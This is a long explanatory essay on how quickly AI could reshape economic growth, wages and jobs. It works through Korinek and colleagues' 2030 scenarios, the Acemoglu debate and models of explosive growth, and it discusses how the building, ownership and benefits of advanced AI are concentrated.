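# How fast AI could reshape economies, and how to keep advanced AI affordable and widely shared

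## The two questions and the economics needed to follow them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as drafting a contract, writing a computer program or reading a medical scan. The economics of AI concerns how much it will add to what the world produces, how soon, and who will own and profit from the result. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, described the outcome he hopes for in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that they can guarantee AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

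A year later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, restated the aim in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that the economy "is beginning to reshape around AI" and that the central question is now how to make advanced AI abundant, affordable and easy enough for everyone to benefit from. Anthropic, a rival developer, argues in a policy paper that growth needs no stimulus and that the hard part is sharing the gains widely. Both companies sell AI, and economists disagree widely about how much growth it will bring. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out paths for the United States that range from less than half a percentage point of extra growth by 2030 to an economy growing 15 percent a year, and they attach no probabilities to them. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026)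 traced most of the disagreement among experts to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will progress.

The first question, about speed, is whether AI can reorganise production, work and incomes within a few years, or whether bottlenecks and slow adoption will stretch the change over decades. The second, about distribution, is what makes advanced AI cheap or expensive, why so few institutions build and own it, and what would spread access, income and control more widely.

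### Why speed and distribution belong together

The faster AI changes the economy, the less time anyone has to correct how the gains are shared. Retraining programmes, tax laws and new data centres all take years to put in place.

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models how the speed of AI adoption affects workers. In the model, AI eventually takes over the same share of work however fast it spreads. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slow path, and 4.4 years on the fast path. Workers who lose their jobs queue for retraining, and the supply of instructors, training places and credentials caps how many can finish in a year. Levy Yeyati sets this cap at the largest yearly inflow on the slow path, 2.625 percent of the workforce. Peak inflow rises in proportion to speed, so on the fast path it reaches nearly 9 percent and the queue lengthens.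 Workers who finish retraining arrive together in the same sectors and push wages there down for a while. Staying in the queue becomes less attractive, so more people settle for disability benefits or early retirement. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8 percent on the slow path and 26 percent on the fast path.

The fast path also brings higher productivity sooner. For it to come out ahead, AI must still have at least 7.2 percent to add to labour productivity, on a welfare measure that counts the value of free time to people who aren't working, or 12 percent if only market output counts. These figures come from a calibrated model and depend heavily on the retraining cap. With the highest retraining capacity that Levy Yeyati considers, the 7.2 percent falls to 3.4 percent. The welfare measure also gives a displaced worker's loss no more weight than anyone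 else's gain, so a reader who cares about inequality would require a larger productivity gain.

Speed also affects the owners of capital. Over the long run, firms can always build more machines, competition brings the return on them back to its usual level, and the gains from AI end up in wages. But over a few years, machines are scarce and their owners earn more. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the average wage in 2030 is 1.9 percent higher than it would have been without AI. If the supply of capital had fully caught up by then, the average wage would be about 5.5 percent higher.

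### Four things that can become concentrated

Altman's phrase "not too concentrated" could refer to the ability to build the best models, access to those models, the income from them, or political power. One of these can be concentrated while another is widely shared.

The ability to build depends first on money. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces this to large fixed costs, which favour firms that can fund huge projects themselves or reserve scarce equipment years ahead. How concentrated the ability looks depends on whether one counts developers or countries. A standard index adds up the squares of each producer's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a field of many small producers scores close to zero. The makers of frontier models scored only about 490 by developer in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain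 chokepoints. The score by country was about 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all of the makers are American or Chinese. The 2026 figure rests on just 23 models released by July. The study's 2025 sample defines "frontier" broadly enough to include 164 models; counting only the top handful would probably give a much higher score by developer.

Access means being able to use a model, usually by renting it. The owner keeps control of a rented model (*AI Narrative Breakdown*, 2026) and can therefore change the price or the terms.

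Income can stay concentrated even where access to AI is equal. Suppose two shopkeepers ask a chatbot where to open a second shop, and both get the same good answer. Only the one with savings can act on it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that the same applies to whole economies, because once everyone can analyse the same information, the advantage goes to whoever has the most capital to use it. Some proposals therefore target income directly. One is a public wealth fund, which is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or the state.

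Political power is the capacity to make decisions that bind other people. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models help users who seek to shift power, cites Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration as a combination of acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment, in which a group gains power, others lose theirs, and the arrangement becomes hard to undo. Altman treats political power as separate from access to AI. In *Our principles* (2026), he promises to give everyone AI and adds that democratic processes, not only AI laboratories, should settle the key decisions about it.

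OpenAI shows that access to AI can spread widely without ownership spreading with it. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. By early December it had more than 1.2 billion, of whom over 100 million paid, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site DoNews (2026). When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held 26 percent of the business, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation alone appoints the board. The roughly 300 million users added between February and December may benefit a great deal from the service, but signing up gave them no share or vote. Any increase in the company's value goes to its shareholders, although the foundation's stake serves a charitable mission.

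### The economic terms

Economists who study automation break jobs down into tasks. A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract, that a person or a machine can perform. Suppose the staff of a small law office review contracts and meet clients. Contract review is automated when software does it from start to finish, and augmented when a lawyer working with the software reviews two contracts in the time one used to take. Both can happen in the same office on the same day because the office can adopt AI one contract at a time, so Korinek and colleagues treat each performance of a task as a separate case.

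Whether AI automates work or augments it affects the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers. Korinek and colleagues start from a labour share of 60 percent for the United States; the other 40 percent, the capital share, goes to owners. When the office automates a review, all of the lawyer's pay for that review goes to the owners of the software and machines, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the lawyer. With augmentation, a person still does the work and is paid for it.

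Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. If national income rises from 100 to 120 and total pay rises from 60 to 66, a fixed number of workers earn 10 percent more, but their share drops from 60 to 55 percent. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives this result from a model that treats AI as a form of capital, in which output rises faster than the wage. In that model, wages fall only if AI replaces labour more easily than existing estimates suggest.

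Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If the law office keeps the same lawyers, hours and computers but handles 103 cases instead of 100, its TFP has risen by 3 percent. If it handles 103 because it hired another lawyer, its TFP may not have changed.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task or input makes up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 between tasks. At that value, if contract reviews become 10 percent cheaper relative to client meetings, customers buy only about 5 percent more reviews per meeting. Below one, each task is hard to replace, and this puts a ceiling on what cheap AI can do. Suppose output *Y* depends equally on the amounts of the two tasks, *a* and *b*, both of which start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5,

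*Y* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

Ten times as many reviews raise output from 1 to 1.82. Even an unlimited supply of reviews would raise it only to 2, because someone still has to meet the clients. Meetings have become the weak link, a task that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. With an elasticity of 2, there would be no ceiling, and ten times as many reviews would multiply output by about 4.3. Published estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of one, which explains much of the disagreement about growth.

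A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy can use and that people build further inventions on. Electricity is the usual example. Altman and Pachocki describe it reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, where it brought light after dark, electric pumps, refrigerators and radio, though many of the benefits reached people unevenly. Diffusion is economists' term for a technology's spread from first use to routine use across firms, people and countries. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes AI as becoming a general-purpose technology, and argues that its effects depend on what AI can do, who owns the infrastructure, and who can get energy and computing power. Some economists also study explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, for example from 2 percent a year to 4 and then 8, while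 an ordinary economy's rate would stay near 2.

### The technical terms, and what AI can do now

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by training the model on data. Compute is the chips and data centres they use to train and run it, along with the supporting memory, networking, electricity and cooling. Training takes a great deal of compute before the model brings in any revenue. Inference, which means running the trained model to answer questions or do work, takes a little more with each request. Altman put the average ChatGPT query in mid-2025 at 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second, but a job that needs hundreds of steps uses far more.

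Developers measure and price text in tokens, small chunks that may be a whole word or a piece of one. If a developer charges two dollars per million tokens, having the model read a 5,000-token contract costs one cent, plus a charge for the text it writes in reply.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters other people can download and run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) argues that openness alone does not distribute power because the download does not include chips, data or trained staff.

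As of December 2026, frontier models write software, analyse documents and images, and help with scientific research. They also work as agents, planning and carrying out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the agents the company introduced in September can take on ongoing responsibilities, whereas earlier chatbots answered one request at a time. AI developers also use the models in their own research, and Altman and Pachocki expect that AI systems working alongside staff may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Manufacturers, banks, hospitals and public offices all use AI in some form. AI is further behind in physical work such as rewiring a house, which a model can plan but an electrician still has to do.

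## How automating tasks changes output, wages and jobs

Korinek and colleagues' model turns beliefs about AI into figures for American output, wages and jobs in 2030. It divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), where AI affects their tasks directly. AI affects everyone else, from cooks to electricians, only through changes in what the rest of the economy buys and pays.

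Six inputs matter most. The size of the productivity gain depends on the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, how often people use it on those tasks, and how much they gain each time. Who benefits and who loses work depends on how much of AI's use is automation, how many new tasks appear for people as old ones disappear, and how easily displaced workers can move into the other group of occupations.

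In the "substantial" scenario, the middle one of three, AI affects 30 percent of tasks by 2030, weighted by the wages employers paid for them before AI. People use AI 40 percent of the time on those tasks, or in 12 percent of all work. When they use it, output per hour rises by 57 percent (0.45 on a logarithmic scale). Three quarters of the use is automation, and one new human task appears for every four that AI takes over.

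Only the starting points rest on data. Korinek and colleagues put the affected share of work at 14 percent in mid-2026, using records of the work people do with Anthropic's Claude models. They estimate that AI was used in 10 percent of that affected work. A Census Bureau survey had found 18 percent of firms using AI in late 2025, but a firm that uses AI may use it on only a few tasks. Together, the 14 and 10 percent estimates imply that AI had a part in 1.4 percent of American work in mid-2026. Over the next three and a half years, that figure would have to grow more than eightfold to reach the substantial scenario and about twentyfold to reach the "extreme" one.

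### The productivity sum

Multiplying the labour share by the first three inputs gives the rise in TFP:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percent.

Of every $100 the economy spends, $60 pays for labour. AI affects tasks that account for $18 of this, and people use it on $7.20 worth. A gain of 0.45 on that $7.20 comes to $3.24, which implies a 3.24 percent rise in total productivity. This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that in an efficient economy, a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity by the saving times that activity's share of spending. The approximation becomes less accurate as savings grow, and the exact figure here is 2.9 percent. The result is the same whether AI automates the work or augments the worker, because only the fall in cost counts.

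GDP rises by much more than 3 percent in this scenario, ending 8.3 percent above its path without AI. Most of the difference comes from investment. AI makes data centres and other equipment more profitable, so firms build more of them, and by 2030 the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would have been. Capital earns a little over 40 percent of income, so the extra capital adds more than 5 percent to output. Higher unemployment reduces the gain by about half a percentage point. A GDP forecast can therefore show a much larger gain than a TFP forecast even when both make the same assumptions about AI.

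### Acemoglu's smaller estimate, and a reply

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, used the same kind of calculation and got a far smaller answer. He began with an estimate that AI could affect tasks worth about 20 percent of GDP. He then assumed that firms would save money by using AI on only 23 percent of those tasks, a figure taken from a study of computer vision. Two studies of workers using AI suggested an average saving of 27 percent. The result was a TFP gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

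MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the published estimate slightly lower, at about 0.05 points a year, with GDP up by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade. In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected TFP to rise by roughly 0.55 percent over ten years, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) replied to the working-paper version. They kept the formula but replaced three of its four inputs, and estimated a gain nearly ten times as large.

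| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Korinek and colleagues, substantial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Share of those on which people use it | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Gain per use | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total TFP gain | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Period | ten years | ten years | by 2030 | by 2030 |

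Aghion and Bunel's most persuasive change is to allow for AI getting cheaper. The 23 percent figure is based on the assumption that AI will be no cheaper to use in ten years. They cite an estimate that computing costs have been falling by 22 percent a year. At that rate, within a decade AI would pay for itself on about half of the tasks it could do. This change alone would roughly double Acemoglu's figure, to about 1.5 percent over ten years.

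The biggest change also has the weakest support. Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from a study based on the abilities jobs require, whereas studies that rated individual tasks found about 20 percent. The 60 percent is also a share of tasks, and they assume that the share of GDP is similar. Estimates depend heavily on how exposure is defined. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which follows Acemoglu's framework with its own inputs, counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

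To estimate the gain per use, Aghion and Bunel include an experiment in which programmers improved by 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because the programming task was too narrow. Across all combinations of plausible inputs, they estimate that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual growth, with 0.68 as their central case. They check this against history. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. This check assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is part of what Acemoglu disputes.

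Data on what people do with Claude give 0.7 to 1.8 points a year in the same framework, according to *AI Economics* (2026). But people probably choose to give a chatbot the tasks it does well. One estimate from Claude conversations puts the gain per use at 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, which would make a worker nearly five times as productive. Korinek and colleagues start from about a quarter of that logarithmic gain, in line with field trials.

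Another objection, made in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, is that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the channels that matter most. Aghion and Bunel identify one such channel, the use of AI to produce new ideas, which their own estimate also omits. They caution that a few large firms already control much of the data and computing power and could keep innovative rivals out.

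### How the gain divides between wages and capital

The productivity gain has to go to someone. In the model, it goes either to workers through the wage or to owners through the rental rate, which is what it costs to use a machine for a year:

0.6 × rise in the wage + 0.4 × rise in the rental rate ≈ rise in TFP.

Owners of machines gain first because machines are scarce for a few years, and automation makes them scarcer. When a law office automates contract review, it pays for computing instead of a lawyer. Thousands of other offices do the same, which pushes up the cost of renting computers.

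Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rental rate. In the substantial scenario, the rental rate ends 4.6 percent higher. Capital owners receive about 1.8 points of the 2.9 percent gain in TFP. The remaining 1.1 points raise the average wage by 1.9 percent, or by 2.1 percent in the full simulation, which adds unemployment and research.

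The economists chose the value of 3 by judgement, and nobody has measured it for AI. It is half the long-run value in the research they draw on, but more than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They went above that historical rate because investors around the world can finance a data centre and builders can finish one in a year or two. Whether AI raises or lowers the average wage by 2030 depends on this value. If it were 1, the average wage in 2030 would be 1.6 percent lower than without AI in the substantial scenario and 9.2 percent lower in the extreme one. With unlimited capital, the average wage would be 5.6 and 30.1 percent higher, respectively.

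It also depends on how much each use of AI saves. Suppose a lawyer's contract review costs $100 and software can do it for $95. The office saves $5, the lawyer loses $100 of work, and the office joins the queue for $95 worth of computing. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". When a lot of it happens at once, the rise in the cost of capital can swallow the whole saving and more, and then the average wage falls. In the model, the average wage rises only if the response of capital to its price (the 3 in the baseline) exceeds approximately

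(1/0.6) × [0.4 − 0.5 + *ψ* × ((1 − *ρ*)/*a* − 0.5)],

where *ψ* is the share of AI use that automates, *ρ* is the number of new human tasks per automated task, and *a* is the gain per use. The 0.5s come from the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With the substantial scenario's inputs the threshold is about 1.3, well below 3. If the gain per use were 0.2 instead of 0.45, the threshold would be 3.9, and the average wage would fall slightly although output still rose. On this reasoning, AI that is barely cheaper than people is a greater threat to the average wage than AI that is far better than they are, provided the other inputs stay the same.

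Korinek and colleagues model a bad case of this kind. They keep the reach, use and gain of the substantial scenario but assume that 90 percent of use is automation, that no new tasks appear, that changing occupation is very hard, and that capital responds at 1. GDP still ends 7.2 percent higher, but total labour income falls by the equivalent of 4.3 percent of GDP without AI. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

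In the substantial scenario, automation, net of new tasks, moves about 4 percentage points of national income from workers to owners of capital. Workers regain about 1.2 points because the tasks they still do now limit output, and customers spend a larger share of their money on those tasks. Workers then lose another 0.9 points because capital is scarce. Overall, the labour share falls from 60 to about 56 percent.

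### Who has to change jobs

As AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer people to do them. But the economy is also richer, which raises demand for building, cooking and care, so employment grows in other occupations. By 2030 in the substantial scenario, cognitive employment is 3.9 percent lower than in mid-2026, and employment in other occupations is 4.6 percent higher. Cognitive wages are 0.3 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and other wages are 5.9 percent higher.

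Unemployment comes from two delays. First, cognitive wages adjust slowly, closing half of the gap to their new level each year, and employers lay people off in the meantime. Second, those people struggle to find work in a different field. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job moves between the two groups. To match this, the model treats an hour spent looking for work in the other group as only 17 percent as effective as an hour spent looking in one's own. The substantial scenario lowers that to 8 percent and the extreme scenario to 4 percent, partly because unemployed managers and professionals rarely leave cognitive work. Only 10 percent of those who find a job switch groups, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers.

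When wages fall more slowly, employers lay off more workers. In the extreme scenario, perfectly flexible wages would mean a 42 percent cut in cognitive wages and 2.6 percent unemployment among cognitive workers. With very rigid wages, cognitive wages would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The baseline falls between the two, with wages down 11.5 percent and unemployment at 17.9 percent.

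Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. The paper's model assumes they will, because at its elasticity of 0.5, extra demand uses up only half of the labour that augmentation saves. If demand for cheap legal advice or software were much more responsive, a law office that reviewed contracts faster might need more lawyers.

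### Three versions of 2030

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Extra output per hour when people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, above no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
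| GDP growth, per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, against no-AI path | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, against no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, against no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, against no-AI path | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, against no-AI path | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
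| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario amounts to about ten extra months of ordinary growth. Its TFP gain is the 0.7 percent that Acemoglu first calculated, but it arrives by 2030 rather than over ten years. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than it did at the peak of the dot-com boom in 1999, when growth reached 4.7 percent. The labour share drops almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

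In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by a third but the labour share falls by a quarter, so workers' total income barely changes. Capital income rises by 81.4 percent, so who ends up richer depends mainly on who owns capital. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, and the other occupations together gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the cognitive workers' loss would take a yearly transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. No government has ever compensated people on that scale for a change in technology.

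The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so economic data from 2026 cannot rule any of them out. Peter McCrory, one of the economists, told Axios that "these scenarios are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for the project in August 2026. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. It also asked how much people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Fifty-two percent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to match a skilled professional at making a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40 percent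 said it never would. About 30 percent thought AI saved no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent thought it cut the time at least in half.

The economists converted each respondent's answers into inputs and ran the model on them; respondents did not forecast GDP themselves. The median result was a GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent above the no-AI path. According to Anthropic, about a tenth of respondents held views consistent with the extreme scenario.

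The match with the substantial scenario is weaker evidence than it may seem, partly because the economists used that scenario's own values for inputs the survey did not cover, including new tasks and the supply of capital. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions about 2030. Respondents also expected AI to do less of their own work. Judging by the eight tasks, the median cognitive worker expected AI to handle 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but when asked about their own working hours, the same group put the figure at 27 percent. Using 27 instead of 71 would cut the productivity sum by about three fifths.

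### What the model leaves out

The model does not include capable robots. This matters most in the extreme scenario, where wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because displaced office workers are slow to move into jobs that AI cannot do. Robots that could wire a house or look after a patient would compete for those jobs too. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

The model also leaves out slumps in demand. In a real economy, people who lose their jobs spend less, and the businesses they used to buy from may then lay off staff too. Leaving this out probably makes the unemployment figures for the extreme scenario too low. Several reviewers noted that the model also omits the boost to spending from building data centres, which would work in the opposite direction.

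The model assumes that everyone within a group earns the same wage, so a software engineer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full pay from the first day. Studies find that displaced workers who get new jobs take pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, with the losses falling mainly on people who change occupation. The model therefore understates how much displaced workers lose.

The Anthropic Institute published the paper. The economists used Claude as a research and writing assistant, and their measure of where AI affects work comes from Claude's users. An AI company has an interest in making its product look important, although a scenario with nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed is unlikely to help sell it. The paper sets out its equations, and anyone can change the inputs in an online version. Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did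 not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario should be treated as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

More than one reviewer argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the model, a fixed share of GDP goes to research, so a richer economy does more of it, but new ideas become harder to find and take decades to have their full effect. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Better ideas also don't lead to better AI, because the economists set the path of AI's abilities in advance. The model therefore cannot produce explosive growth, and Korinek and colleagues say its estimate of AI's effect on innovation is likely a lower bound.

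## Whether bottlenecks or feedback loops set the pace of growth

Economists' views of growth beyond 2030 vary much more than Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios. Some expect American growth to rise slowly, from about 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent over half a century, because the work that machines cannot do will hold back everything else. Others have built models in which growth becomes explosive within a decade, because AI does the research that produces better AI. Both groups use much the same equations, but they disagree about a few of the numbers and about whether some necessary work will always need a person.

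### What free work is worth

Both camps start from a production function, a formula that turns amounts of work into output. Divide an economy's tasks into those that AI takes over and those it does not. Write *a* and *b* for the amount of work done on each, both starting at 1, and *s* for the share of spending that went to the first group before AI. With an elasticity of substitution of σ, output is

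*Y* = [*s* × *a*^*r* + (1 − *s*) × *b*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ.

At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula shrinks to

*Y* = 1 / (*s*/*a* + (1 − *s*)/*b*).

Suppose a law office spends 5 percent of its budget on translating documents, and AI makes translation free and unlimited. The term *s*/*a* falls to zero, and output rises from 1 to 1/(1 − 0.05), a gain of about 5 percent. If the free tasks had taken half the budget, output would double. At 95 percent it would rise twentyfold, and at 99 percent a hundredfold. Most of the gain therefore comes when AI takes over the last few tasks.

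For other elasticities, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Once AI does most of the work, small changes in σ change this factor a lot.

| Share of spending on the tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 5% | 1.02 times | 1.05 times | 1.17 times |
| 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
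| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this formula to the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3, the value they prefer. They assume that all cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Doing all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3.

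These calculations hold everything else fixed, including the number of people doing the remaining work, so they are too low over any period long enough for people to change jobs. In the law office that depends equally on contract reviews and client meetings, free reviews double output. If half the staff were reviewers and they then learn to meet clients, the number of meetings also doubles, and output quadruples.

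The main evidence for an elasticity below one is the trend in spending on computers. When something gets cheaper but cannot easily replace other things, people spend a smaller share of their money on it. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. A blog post, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), suggests that even if people in 1970 had known how cheap computing would become, few would have predicted that growth would stay at 2 percent.

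Jones and Tonetti also cite studies of how easily machines replace workers, with most estimates of the elasticity of substitution falling between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those estimates as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by switching a task from a person to a machine.

### What automation added in the past

Jones and Tonetti's paper is still a draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. The March 2026 version, the fourth, splits past growth in TFP into two parts. One is a baseline, made up of how fast people improve at a given task plus any gains not tied to particular tasks. The other is the extra speed at which machines improve, which counts in proportion to capital's share of income:

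TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's).

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, in percent a year, this comes to

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6.

So nearly all the growth came from machines improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, arguing that a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing an essay than a graduate was in 1950.

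A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves no money and adds nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving in a way the worker would not have.

Jones and Tonetti measure automation's contribution by calculating what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become so good at their old tasks that customers would have spent almost nothing on those tasks. Capital's share of income, 42 percent in 2023, would have fallen to nearly zero, and improving the machines further would have achieved very little.

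This calculation requires a record of when firms automated each task, which no statistical agency keeps. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry and judge when machines took over each one. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so each year firms automated about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

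In their January version, Jones and Tonetti called this step the key "weak link" in their results, and the March version shows why. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on machines' lead over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the case for automation as the main source of growth largely disappears. The lost growth also depends on the elasticity, ranging from 57 percent of actual growth at 0.1 to 134 percent at 0.5. It is safer to say that most growth would have been lost than to say 87 percent, and even that depends on ChatGPT's history being roughly right.

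### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. In their slow case, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across private business. In their fast case, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

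In the slow case, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the fast case, growth is already 4.2 percent at the start, about twice the historical rate. It passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income means only that the equations no longer describe a possible economy.

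Slides from a talk Jones gave in May 2026 contain newer simulations. The slow case barely changes. In the fast case, growth starts at 4.7 percent and climbs to 13 percent at the last point marked on the chart, compared with 9.6 percent in the March version.

Jones and Tonetti model three long-run outcomes, in which people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, keep a share that shrinks towards zero, or keep none. In the slow case, the choice of outcome makes almost no difference to growth for 75 years. Much later, growth falls to 0.5 percent a year (the rate at which people improve) in the first outcome, climbs towards 19 percent in the second, and explodes in the third. Someone using the slow case to plan for 2050 would therefore not need to know whether machines can ever do every task.

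Full automation has such a dramatic effect because machines can then build more machines without waiting for people. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that 5 percent of machines wear out each year, and that $2.50 of capital goes with $1 of yearly output. If machines did all the work at that level of productivity, output would grow by

0.20 / 2.5 − 0.05 = 3 percent a year.

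If the machines were twice as productive, growth would be 11 percent, and if they were four times as productive, it would be 27 percent. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the research on AI that could do essentially all work, and found it a robust result that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change, but might not cause it unless production were automated too. The research group Epoch AI also emphasizes production in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

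### When AI improves AI

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and a colleague (2026) study the case in which AI takes over research first. In their model, advances in one field of research make research in other fields more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns work against both loops, since each new idea is harder to find than the last. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns.

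The condition is easiest to see with a single field of research. Let *A* be the level of technology and *R* the amount of research effort, and suppose that

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β.

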